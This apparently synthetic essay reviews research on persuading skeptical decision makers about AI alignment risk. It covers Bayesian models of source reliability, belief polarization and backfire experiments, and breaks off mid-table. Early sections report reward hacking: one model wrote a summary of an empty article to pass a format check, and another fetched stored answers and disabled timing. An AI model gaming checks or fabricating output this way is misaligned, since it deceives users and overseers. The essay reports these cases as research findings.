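# Communicating AI alignment risk to skeptical decision makers: the evidence on what changes minds

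## What alignment risk is, who has to be convinced, and what counts as a changed mind

Alignment risk is the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes serious harm by pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. Researchers call a system with such goals misaligned. The worst form is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this possibility in the early decades of computing. Experts now disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible.

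Company executives, legislators and engineers are the people best placed to act on warnings about AI alignment risk, but many of them doubt those warnings. A natural way to brief them is to start from what they already believe. Studies can test whether this makes them more likely to accept the warnings, and which ways of presenting the evidence increase their doubt.

A small example illustrates misalignment. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave AI models a batch of tasks that included summarizing an article, but the article's file was empty. The researchers had told the models that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the empty file, read the checking program, and submitted a neatly formatted summary of an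 article that did not exist. The summary passed the check but was worthless to the user. Every leading model in the study sometimes exploited its instructions in similar ways in most of the eight settings.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case that is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. The model's code instead fetched the stored correct answer and disabled the timing. When the testers asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3's answer was no all ten times.

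METR also calls the cheating it has seen relatively benign, and an invented summary is far from a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires an AI system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is placed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that August, repeats the judgment but reports growing evidence of the component abilities.

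### Why the claim is hard to convey

The worst case has no precedent that a speaker can point to, and the incidents of 2026 fell far short of it. Laboratory tests provide some of the missing evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they set out to measure and how well their results would apply to real use. None scored high on the second criterion. They add that nobody may be able to produce such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

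The argument also has many steps. Roughly, they are that training rewards a stand-in for what people want, that the system learns to pursue the stand-in, that a more capable system pursues it more effectively, which may include avoiding shutdown because a system that is off achieves nothing, and that the people in charge fail to notice or to stop it. A listener can object at each step. The number of steps between what the listener accepts and what the speaker concludes is the inferential distance, and speakers tend to underestimate it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions about AI voiced by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The guests left about a third of their causal steps unstated. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47, though perhaps only because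 pessimists felt they had to argue harder.

Specialists do not always know the missing steps either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence, the step about shutdown in the argument above, is the tendency of capable agents to seek certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goal. Legislators are unlikely to be more familiar with it than these respondents were.

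How much a claim should move a listener depends partly on source reliability, meaning how likely the listener thinks it is that the speaker is someone whose statements match the facts. Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from firms that build the systems, and a listener may reasonably wonder what those firms gain by issuing them.

### Five kinds of skeptic

"Skeptic" is a loose word here. It covers people who would disagree with one another about nearly everything except the warning.

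Some people think the risk isn't real. In September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a hoax, and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). Koçak and colleagues found a more technical argument among the podcast guests they studied, that AI will lack the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved.

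Others think the risk is far off. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. AI has advanced a good deal since, so this group may well have shrunk. A milder form of this view is that current problems should take priority. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, who, as Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions.

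Another group of skeptics sees warnings of extinction as a sales pitch. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who give such warnings are advertising the importance of their own work and its need for investment, while the damage AI already does goes unnoticed. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise treats the extinction story as one the industry imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sorts such charges into hype, distraction from present harms, and a bid for rules that would shut out competitors. He replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or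 a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that the firms did not invent the worry, but it does not settle whether a particular firm's proposed regulation also suits that firm, which a wary legislator would want to know.

Some people accept the danger but see nothing they could do about it. Their doubt has some basis, since Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the risk's likelihood, nature and timing as unclear, and find it difficult to say at what threshold a model would warrant mandatory measures. Strong pessimism can add to this doubt. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligent system is effectively impossible in the long run. Some listeners will conclude from this that nobody should build one, while others will see no point in acting.

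The remaining skeptics think the remedy is worse than the risk. One of Field's respondents complained that the United States was restricting AI development while "enemy nations" were overtaking it. Someone with this view could agree with the speaker about how likely the danger is and still vote against restrictions.

One person can hold several of these views at once. Trump called the danger a hoax, called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

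No single message can answer all five, because they doubt different propositions. A laboratory demonstration of deceptive behavior is evidence about whether the risk is real, but it is little evidence of how soon the danger might arrive and no evidence of what a law would cost. A message that persuades one skeptic can also reinforce another's doubts. A chief executive's vivid warning might impress someone who thought the danger remote, but someone who suspects such warnings are marketing would see it as more marketing.

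Even among people who argue over the risk itself, more facts about today's systems may not help much. Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements about existential risk to their root premises. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40% of these premises and forecasts 26%. Claims about current facts made up only 19%, about half of what one would expect from their share of the arguments. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the state of the technology. They disagree about how gradually capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study's sample of podcast guests is unusual, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuade them.

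### Executives, legislators and engineers

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The relevant people within those organizations do very different jobs.

Executives decide whether to train or release a model, how much to spend on safeguards, and what the company says in public. They have little time, a competitor's launch can determine their schedule, and they answer to investors for growth. Bengio and colleagues note that firms deploying AI may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account in which Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy in 2017, recalled presenting its executives with ways to avert an arms race between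 AI companies. By Hedley's account, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept going back to how to raise money and win.

Legislators vote on laws and budgets and can hold ministers and companies to account. They have to cover every subject a state deals with, and voters and party leaders usually judge them on matters other than AI. For a short debate on AI safety on 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing with an estimated reading time of about 15 minutes. A peer who read nothing else would have spent that time on misalignment, the likelihood of loss of control, British policy since 2023 and the proposals of several outside organizations. The briefing quotes the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, on AI systems that may evade human control. He evidently expected doubters, because he added, "Given the risk of hype and scaremongering, I will choose my words carefully."

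Engineers and researchers decide how to train a system, which tests to run and which odd results to treat as a problem. They can follow a long technical argument, but few will make time for one outside their specialty. Field emailed 1,090 people a survey that took under ten minutes, plus a reading that took under five. Only 111 people, about one in ten, responded, and 87 of them got past the reading. Employers reward engineers for systems that work, so dealing with a model that cheats on its tasks is an ordinary part of the job. As METR points out, such cheating is bad for users and therefore for business. A danger that might appear several generations of models later is not part of anyone's current work.

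### What counts as a changed mind

Studies of persuasion measure several different things, and headlines tend to run them together.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Probability | The chance a person gives to a claim. The figure before new evidence is the prior; changing it in response to evidence is updating. |
| Confidence | How sure the person is of that figure. |
| Concern | How much the risk worries the person, or how high it ranks among other problems. |
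| Trust in the speaker | Whether the person thinks the speaker honest and competent. |
| Policy support | Agreement with a particular law or measure. |
| Public commitment | A statement, signature or pledge under the person's own name. |
| Action | A vote, a budget, a delayed release, a new test. |

These can change separately. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. A message could also lower a listener's estimate of the risk but raise their support for a policy, if it made the policy look cheap. Commitments may not lead to action, either. Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, and the new government reaffirmed the promise in the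 King's Speech. When the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing for January 2026, the government had published no such bill.

Probability is a shaky measure, though it looks like the most exact of these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys give substantially different results when researchers reword the question. A shift of a few percentage points may mean little unless both groups answered an identically worded question.

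Good communication moves listeners toward what the evidence supports, which may mean a lower estimate of the risk. A speaker who frightens people more than the evidence warrants has persuaded them but informed them badly. There is no agreed figure to score listeners against. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe and LeCun's of effectively zero. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", a term they use for the strength and direction of the evidence, not for a probability. They recommend sustained investment in testing rather than dismissal or short-term alarm.

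We can ask whether strong evidence moves the listener more than weak evidence does, and whether the listener also takes in findings that weaken the speaker's case. Situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, is a fair test. Uuk and colleagues looked at systems available up to mid-2025 and found that the better evidence leaned against models having this ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when they are being tested. An honest briefing would include both findings.

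Judging the evidence requires a few terms from study design. Under random assignment, chance decides which participant gets which message, so the groups should differ only in what they read. A control group gets a neutral message or none, and its answers show how participants would have responded without the message being tested. Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If support goes from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or 10% of its starting level.

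Field's survey contained a small experiment of this sort. Each participant read a randomly assigned text, either one of three warnings about technology or, as the control, a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had an effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a simpler design, surveying people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University. Before anyone spoke, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Any change in the attendees' opinions is therefore a poor guide to how a doubtful legislator would respond.

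## Why a careful listener may reject an alarming claim: models of belief change

A reader who believes that vaccinating children does not cause autism sees an acquaintance claim online that it does. She could take the claim a little more seriously or think a little less of the acquaintance. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) uses this example to argue that doing both seems rational, because she is certain about neither the claim nor the person making it. A legislator who hears that AI systems may escape human control is in much the same position, because he cannot check the claim and may have met the speaker only a few minutes earlier.

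The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann turned this idea into a Bayesian model in 2003. In the model, beliefs are probabilities that change by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. The model is simple enough to work through by hand. It gives a precise reason for starting from what a listener already believes and shows when doing so is useless.

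### Judging the claim and the speaker together

The listener starts with a probability *h* that the claim is true and a probability *r* that the speaker is reliable. In this model, a reliable speaker makes no mistakes and asserts the claim only if it is true. An unreliable speaker asserts it with probability *a*, whether or not it is true.

Take a listener who gives an alarming claim a 5% chance of being true, thinks the speaker 60% likely to be reliable, and supposes that an unreliable speaker would make the claim half the time. In 1,000 such meetings, this is what the listener should expect:

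| Situation | Meetings | Meetings in which the speaker asserts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, speaker reliable | 30 | 30 |
| Claim true, speaker unreliable | 20 | 10 |
| Claim false, speaker reliable | 570 | 0 |
| Claim false, speaker unreliable | 380 | 190 |

The listener hears the assertion in 230 meetings. The claim is true in 40 of them, so belief should rise from 5% to 17%. But the speaker is reliable in only 30 of them, so trust should fall from 60% to 13%. In general:

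Belief after the assertion = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Trust after the assertion = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

If a listener's initial belief in the claim is 40% instead of 5%, the same words from the same speaker raise that belief to 73% and lower trust in the speaker only to 55%.

In this model, an assertion raises the listener's belief in the claim as long as the listener gives the speaker some chance of being reliable. But trust in the speaker rises only when *h* is greater than *a*, and it falls when the listener thinks the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable speaker is to make it. The skeptic at 5% now believes the claim more and trusts the speaker less, but would still say no if asked for a yes or no.

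The lost trust makes the speaker less persuasive on the next topic. An assertion from a speaker with 60% trust multiplies the listener's odds that a claim is true by 4, so odds of 1 to 19 (5%) become 4 to 19 (17%). At 13% trust, the multiplier is 1.3. If someone opens a briefing with the alarming claim and then says that a particular safety test works, the second statement will do very little to change the listener's mind.

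### Opening with something the listener can check

The speaker could instead begin with a claim that the listener can confirm, such as METR's record of o3 cheating on its programming task. If an unreliable speaker would have made that claim half the time, the listener's trust rises from 60% to 75%. When the speaker then makes the alarming claim, the listener's belief in it reaches 27%.

The confirmed fact may also be evidence for the alarming claim. If the fact is about twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the prior from 5% to 10% before the speaker says anything alarming, and the final probability is 44%.

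| Opening | Prior for the alarming claim | Trust before it | Belief after it | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Confirmed claim on an unrelated matter | 5% | 75% | 27% | 23% |
| Confirmed claim that supports the alarming one | 10% | 75% | 44% | 38% |

The gain depends on opening with a claim that an unreliable speaker might have gotten wrong. Telling a senator that chatbots sometimes make things up earns almost no trust, because a salesman or a crank would say so too. In the formula, *a* for that opening is close to 1, and trust stays at about 60%. If an unreliable speaker would have made the opening claim only one time in ten, trust rises to 94% and the listener's belief in the alarming claim to 62%. By this reasoning, a two-year-old forecast that the listener can compare with what happened is a better opening than a platitude that everyone accepts.

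An ideal reasoner would arrive at the same 27% whichever claim came first. After hearing the alarming claim and then the checkable one, they would go back and give the alarming claim more weight. Merdes and colleagues point out that this requires remembering every past report and recalculating from the original beliefs, which they think unrealistic. A listener who updates only once on each claim ends at 17% if the alarming claim comes first. The case for *starting* with common ground, rather than just including it somewhere, therefore depends on listeners not going back to reweigh earlier claims.

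### Where the result breaks

Halving or doubling *a*, which reflects the listener's theory of why a person might make such a claim without good grounds, changes the results more than one might expect. A skeptic who regards extinction warnings as a sales pitch will think an AI executive likely to issue one whether or not it is true. With *a* at 90%, belief in the alarming claim reaches only 12% and trust drops to 8%. With *a* at 10%, as it might be for an engineer who will lose her job for giving the warning, belief reaches 46% and trust falls only to 43%.

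In the model, reliability is also a single quality that carries over from one subject to another. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of a carpenter, who knows about wood but may know nothing useful about neurosurgery. A listener may likewise think that an engineer is excellent on what current AI models do but no better than anyone else on what later ones will do. The checkable opening then increases the listener's trust in the engineer only on current models, and belief in the alarming claim stays at 17%.

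Reliable speakers never err in this model, so if a speaker's opening claim turns out to be false, the listener's trust falls to zero and nothing the speaker says afterwards changes the listener's beliefs. Real listeners are presumably more forgiving. Still, if a speaker opens with a striking anecdote and the listener's staff later find that it was exaggerated, the speaker would have done better to leave it out.

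The figures so far also assume that the listener has only the speaker's word, which is no longer true when the speaker offers evidence. Bovens and Hartmann extended the model to a speaker who reports a consequence of the claim, such as a test result, and leaves the conclusion to the listener. Suppose the result would turn up 90% of the time if the alarming claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Reporting it raises the listener's belief in the claim from 5% to only 9%, but trust in the speaker falls to 50%, rather than to 13% as it does after a bare assertion. The speaker persuades less at first but keeps most of the listener's trust, which is worthwhile for anyone who expects a second meeting.

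A speaker who loses trust by making an alarming claim can regain it if others independently make the same claim. In the model, if each speaker starts with 60% trust, belief in the claim is 17% after one speaker, 46% after two and 77% after three, while trust in the first speaker recovers from 13% to 34% and then 58%. Madsen and colleagues found this fall and recovery in their participants' ratings. Ratings fell again when participants learned that the speakers had a common background, as the model implies. Three witnesses who used to work at the same AI company may therefore be little more persuasive than one, if the legislator hears about the connection.

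Finally, the listener may think the speaker is wrong more often than right. A model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows for such speakers, so an assertion can lower the listener's belief in a claim, which cannot happen in the Bovens and Hartmann model. If the listener gives an alarming claim a 5% chance of being true and expects the speaker to be right only three times in ten, hearing the speaker assert it lowers that chance to about 2%.

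People's judgments of a claim and of its speaker do seem to influence each other. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants to rate claims from 0 to 10, such as whether valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, before and after learning who had made them. A reliable source, such as a nurse, raised the average rating by 1.8 points in one sample and 2.2 in the other. An unreliable source, such as a drug addict, lowered it by 0.7 and 1.7 points. The researchers also tested how claims affected the perceived reliability of the speaker. Speakers who said something expected gained about half a point in both samples. Those who said something unexpected lost 1.1 points in the first sample and 0.2 in the second, where the result was too uncertain to show whether there was an effect. The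 prediction that alarming claims reduce trust in the speaker is therefore supported in only one of the two samples, and the claims tested were about subjects such as coughs and racehorses.

Whether listeners *should* judge speakers this way is a separate question. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each received ten reports from one source. Those who kept revising their trust according to whether the reports matched their beliefs ended up hardly more accurate than those who kept their trust fixed at 66%. Checking a speaker's past statements against known outcomes works better, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. A skeptic who dismisses an alarming speaker is reasoning coherently but may still be wrong about that speaker.

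### How two reasonable people can move apart

Disagreement about a speaker is one example of how different background assumptions can lead people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

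Jern and colleagues worked out when this can happen. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and no other factor affects the evidence, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however far apart they start. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when a third factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor. In the chess game, that factor is who plays white, and with AI it is often why somebody published the evidence. For example, two officials read that a company has caught its own model deceiving testers. One assumes that companies admit such things only when they have to, while the other assumes that a company with a harmless product invents drama to make it look powerful. Both could accept every sentence of the company's account and still disagree more than they did before reading it.

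In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both became more convinced of their views after reading one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it did not. Many psychologists considered this irrational. Jern and colleagues instead explain it with an example in which Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and that most experts believe it does not. She also assumes that research on the subject is reliable if the experts are right and no better than a coin toss if they are wrong. Conflicting studies therefore suggest to her that the experts are wrong and the death penalty does deter crime. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, her belief rises to about 88%. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, and his drops from 20% to 12%.

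The researchers do not claim that the participants in 1979 actually reasoned like this, only that the results cannot rule it out. In their own experiment, they gave 417 people a made-up medical case, a chart of how common four diseases were, and two contradictory test results. In one condition, the sensible response was to dismiss the result that pointed to the rarer disease and become more certain of the original diagnosis. When participants were reminded that the two tests could not both be right, 43% did become more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition. People can therefore polarize for good reasons, although without the reminder the most common response was to become less certain.

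Climate change is a closer case to AI, because it also involves experts, an alarming conclusion and a distrustful minority. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky studied 325 Americans and 400 Australians, and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Across both countries, participants who read this message estimated scientific agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who did not. In Australia, acceptance of human-caused warming increased most among supporters of free markets, who had been the most doubtful. In the United States, the strongest supporters of free markets accepted human-caused warming less if they had read the message, and also trusted climate scientists less.

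The researchers then fitted a network of probabilities to the answers to see which beliefs would make this pattern rational. For Americans who distrusted climate scientists, the fitted chance of a scientific consensus was 84% if human-caused warming was false and under 5% if it was true. Such a person expects scientists to agree on a falsehood, so news of their agreement counts as evidence against human-caused warming. The corresponding Australian figure for a consensus if warming was false was 48%. This stronger form of the sales-pitch problem suggests that a survey showing how many AI researchers fear extinction may not persuade a listener who thinks AI researchers would say that anyway.

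The effects were small, though, and for acceptance of warming, the interaction that indicates a difference between the countries fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also compared people who read the message with different people who did not, so it did not observe anyone changing their mind. Cook and Lewandowsky cite another American study in which conservatives moved further toward accepting the science than liberals did. Measuring how often contrary evidence backfires requires larger experiments.

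In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a deeper objection to explanations of this kind. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The listener in the worked example meets this condition, with a 23% chance of hearing the claim asserted and ending at 17%, and a 77% chance of hearing it denied and ending near 1%, which averages to 5%. Surprising evidence can therefore move a rational person's beliefs away from a neighbor's, but the person cannot predict the direction in advance. Real people often can predict it. By the standard rules, someone who says "I know I'll come out of that briefing more skeptical than I went in" should already be more skeptical. Dorst drops some of the standard assumptions and defends predictable polarization as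 rational, while others would see it as a sign of bias.

A legislator who attends a briefing on AI catastrophe already expects the speaker to warn of catastrophe, and so learns nothing new from the warning. Only information the legislator could not have predicted, such as an unfamiliar test result or an unexpected concession, should make any difference.

### Three other explanations

Motivated reasoning is the most popular alternative. On this account, people weigh evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, who made the classic case for it in 1990, added that people still need a justification they can regard as reasonable, so they cannot believe whatever they like. A chief executive whose company depends on releasing a model next month has an obvious reason to find the alignment literature unconvincing. Starting from the executive's own beliefs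 will help only if it makes the conclusion less unwelcome. If the conclusion is still that the release should wait, the executive will accept the starting points and find fault with a later step.

The usual evidence for motivated reasoning is that people with different politics judge the same facts differently. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) object that these people also start with different beliefs about the world, which could produce the same pattern. They measured those prior beliefs, and used time pressure and a distracting task to limit how much some participants could think. If people used their reasoning to defend their party, more thinking should have widened the partisan gap. It did not widen the gap once the researchers accounted for prior beliefs, but it did make people's judgments more consistent with what they already believed about climate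 change. This is evidence against one version of the theory, in which people defend their party through deliberate thought, but a quicker and less conscious bias remains possible.

The 1979 death penalty experiment shows how hard it is to tell bias from reasonable doubt. Participants rated the study that agreed with them about 2.5 points higher on a 17-point scale. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that this could be reasonable, since anyone should be suspicious of a report of a miracle cure. They objected that participants used evidence they had already discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it. Jern and colleagues reply that a doctor who dismisses an improbable test result is right to rely more on the remaining one. The charge of bias therefore holds only against someone who has no independent view about how studies go wrong.

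Social judgment theory locates the obstacle in how listeners perceive the message. In their 1961 book *Social Judgment*, Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland argued that people judge every position on an issue by its distance from their own. They accept a range of positions near their own, reject those further away, and are unsure about those in between. A message in the acceptable range seems closer to the listener's view than it is, while one in the rejected range seems unfair and more extreme than it is. People who care a great deal about an issue reject more positions on it.

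A speaker applying this theory would ask a skeptical minister to accept that AI companies should test their models for deception, and would leave extinction for a later conversation. The theory also predicts a problem with this approach, which its users sometimes forget. If a message is well inside the range the minister finds acceptable, it may sound like something the government already believes, so the minister agrees warmly but changes nothing.

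Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, that when a specialist states a conclusion without the steps leading to it, listeners cannot see the support for it and decide that the speaker is foolish or arrogant. He argued that speakers skip these steps because people evolved in small groups where everyone knew roughly the same things, so they expect to be understood after one step of explanation, even when a specialist's argument may need many. He advised starting with something the audience already accepts and going forward one step at a time. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, and he offered no experiment, but Koçak and colleagues found unstated steps in podcast guests' arguments, which suggests that the gap he describes is common.

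If an argument has five steps and a listener gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the listener should give the whole argument a 33% chance. At 90% a step, the figure is 59%. Most skeptics do not doubt every step equally. Suppose a listener gives four steps 90% and one step, perhaps that a capable system would resist shutdown, only 20%. The whole argument then has a 13% chance. Proving the four easy steps beyond doubt would raise that to 20%, whereas persuading the listener to give the hard one 60% would raise it to 39%. Common ground is therefore useful as a way to reach the disputed step, and a speaker who spends the whole meeting on it will make little progress.

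### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

All four accounts recommend starting from what the audience believes, so a study that finds the practice works will not show why.

| Account | Why common ground should help | When it should fail | Distinctive observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | A confirmed claim raises trust in the speaker | Anyone would have made the opening claim | An accurate opening on an unrelated subject still helps |
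| Motivated reasoning | The conclusion looks less threatening | Accepting the conclusion still costs the listener something | Changing only that cost changes how listeners rate the evidence |
| Social judgment | The message falls within the acceptable range | The listener hears only what they already thought | Listeners who disagree remember the message as more extreme than it was |
| Inferential distance | It supplies the first step of the argument | Later steps are still missing | Adding the missing steps helps even when trust stays the same |

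Social judgment theory and the source-reliability model both imply that moderately surprising claims shift opinion more than wildly surprising ones, so studies that find this pattern don't favor either explanation. In the source-reliability model, with trust at 60% and *a* at 50%, an assertion raises belief most, by about 33 percentage points, when the listener starts at one in three, and the gain shrinks toward zero as the claim becomes less believable. A better test would ask listeners afterwards what the speaker said. If a speaker put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and skeptics recall a prediction of doom, they have misperceived the claim, and neither Bayesian model includes misperception.

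Another useful design would split the briefing between two speakers. The first gives the opening that the listener can confirm, and the second, a stranger to both the listener and the first speaker, makes the alarming claim. Most of the opening's benefit should disappear if it works by building trust in the speaker, but the benefit should remain if it works by supplying a missing step.

A test for motivated reasoning should keep the evidence and the speaker the same and change only the consequences for the listener, for instance by attaching a cheap remedy in one version and an expensive one in another. But if the speaker proposes the remedy, the listener also learns something about the speaker's motives. A company that proposes a licensing system its rivals cannot afford, for example, gives listeners a good reason to trust it less. Someone other than the speaker should therefore propose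 the remedy.

Of these experiments, the last one Collins and colleagues ran, with 416 people, comes closest to such a test. Participants read that a speaker had said something either expected or unexpected, then rated a second, neutral claim by the same speaker that did not depend on the first. For example, a nurse who had recommended valium for a cough then said that a new medicine prevents heart attacks and strokes. Ratings of the second claim were 0.64 points lower on the 10-point scale after an unexpected opening than after an expected one, which fits the idea that listeners carry trust from one claim to the next. But an expected opening raised ratings by only 0.09 points compared with no opening, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The expected openings were only plausible, and participants could not confirm them, so the experiment does not test the 75% trust assumed in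 the worked example. The results support the advice to avoid opening with something that sounds absurd more than the advice to open with something agreeable.

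## Experiments on whether contrary evidence backfires

If alarming evidence made skeptics more skeptical, someone briefing a doubtful minister about AI would often do better to leave it out. A backfire effect occurs when evidence against a belief makes a person hold that belief more strongly than they would have without it. Ignoring the evidence or giving it too little weight does not count as backfire. Bayesian models of belief allow for backfire but cannot show how often it occurs. Two sets of experiments on American students persuaded many people that it was common, but much larger experiments have since found almost none.

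### The experiments behind the worry

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student answered six questions about gun control or affirmative action, read arguments from both sides, and answered the same questions again. Taber and Lodge asked students to be even-handed, but those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue mostly rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing arguments. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts, nearly everything they wrote about opposing arguments was criticism.

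Many of these students also finished with more extreme positions. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, positions became about 27% more extreme on average. Taber and Lodge acknowledged that many earlier studies had looked for such polarization by comparing people's answers before and after, and had failed to find it. They suspected that the arguments in those studies had been too dull to provoke anyone.

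Everyone read a balanced set of arguments, so this is not quite a backfire effect. The study had no group that read only opposing arguments and no group that read no arguments, so the results cannot show the effect of opposing arguments alone. The groups that polarized also had only about 40 students each, and some of the results were statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

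In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested backfire more directly. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the Midwest a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would have passed weapons to terrorists. A randomly chosen group read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who didn't read about the report agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who did. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%.

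In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students and a simpler version of the article. This time the correction about weapons worked on conservatives. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue did backfire. Among conservatives, 36% of those who did not read the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did, but this comparison was based on 60 people. The researchers also corrected a claim that liberals were more likely to believe, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only restricted federal funding for it. This correction had no clear effect on liberals. A fifth experiment, about a claim in a Michael Moore film, also found no notable effect.

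Two of the five experiments found a backfire effect, and in the first of those two, a few different answers would have changed the result. The wording may also have contributed. The 2005 question asked whether Iraq had weapons but hid or destroyed them right before American forces arrived, so a participant could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still say yes. Nyhan and Reifler thought the simpler question they used in 2006 might have left less room for this reasoning.

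### Looking for it again

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected claims on 52 issues, including polarized political issues, where backfire should be most likely, and none of the corrections backfired. These results don't rule out backfire on other subjects or in other countries, as Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out.

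A correction settles a point of fact, whereas most evidence about alignment risk bears on a question that nobody can yet settle. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, used evidence and arguments of this less conclusive kind. All three of their experiments recorded people's opinions in an earlier survey and then randomly assigned what they would see:

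| Subject | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122 | Graphs suggesting that gun laws work, graphs suggesting that they fail, or nothing |
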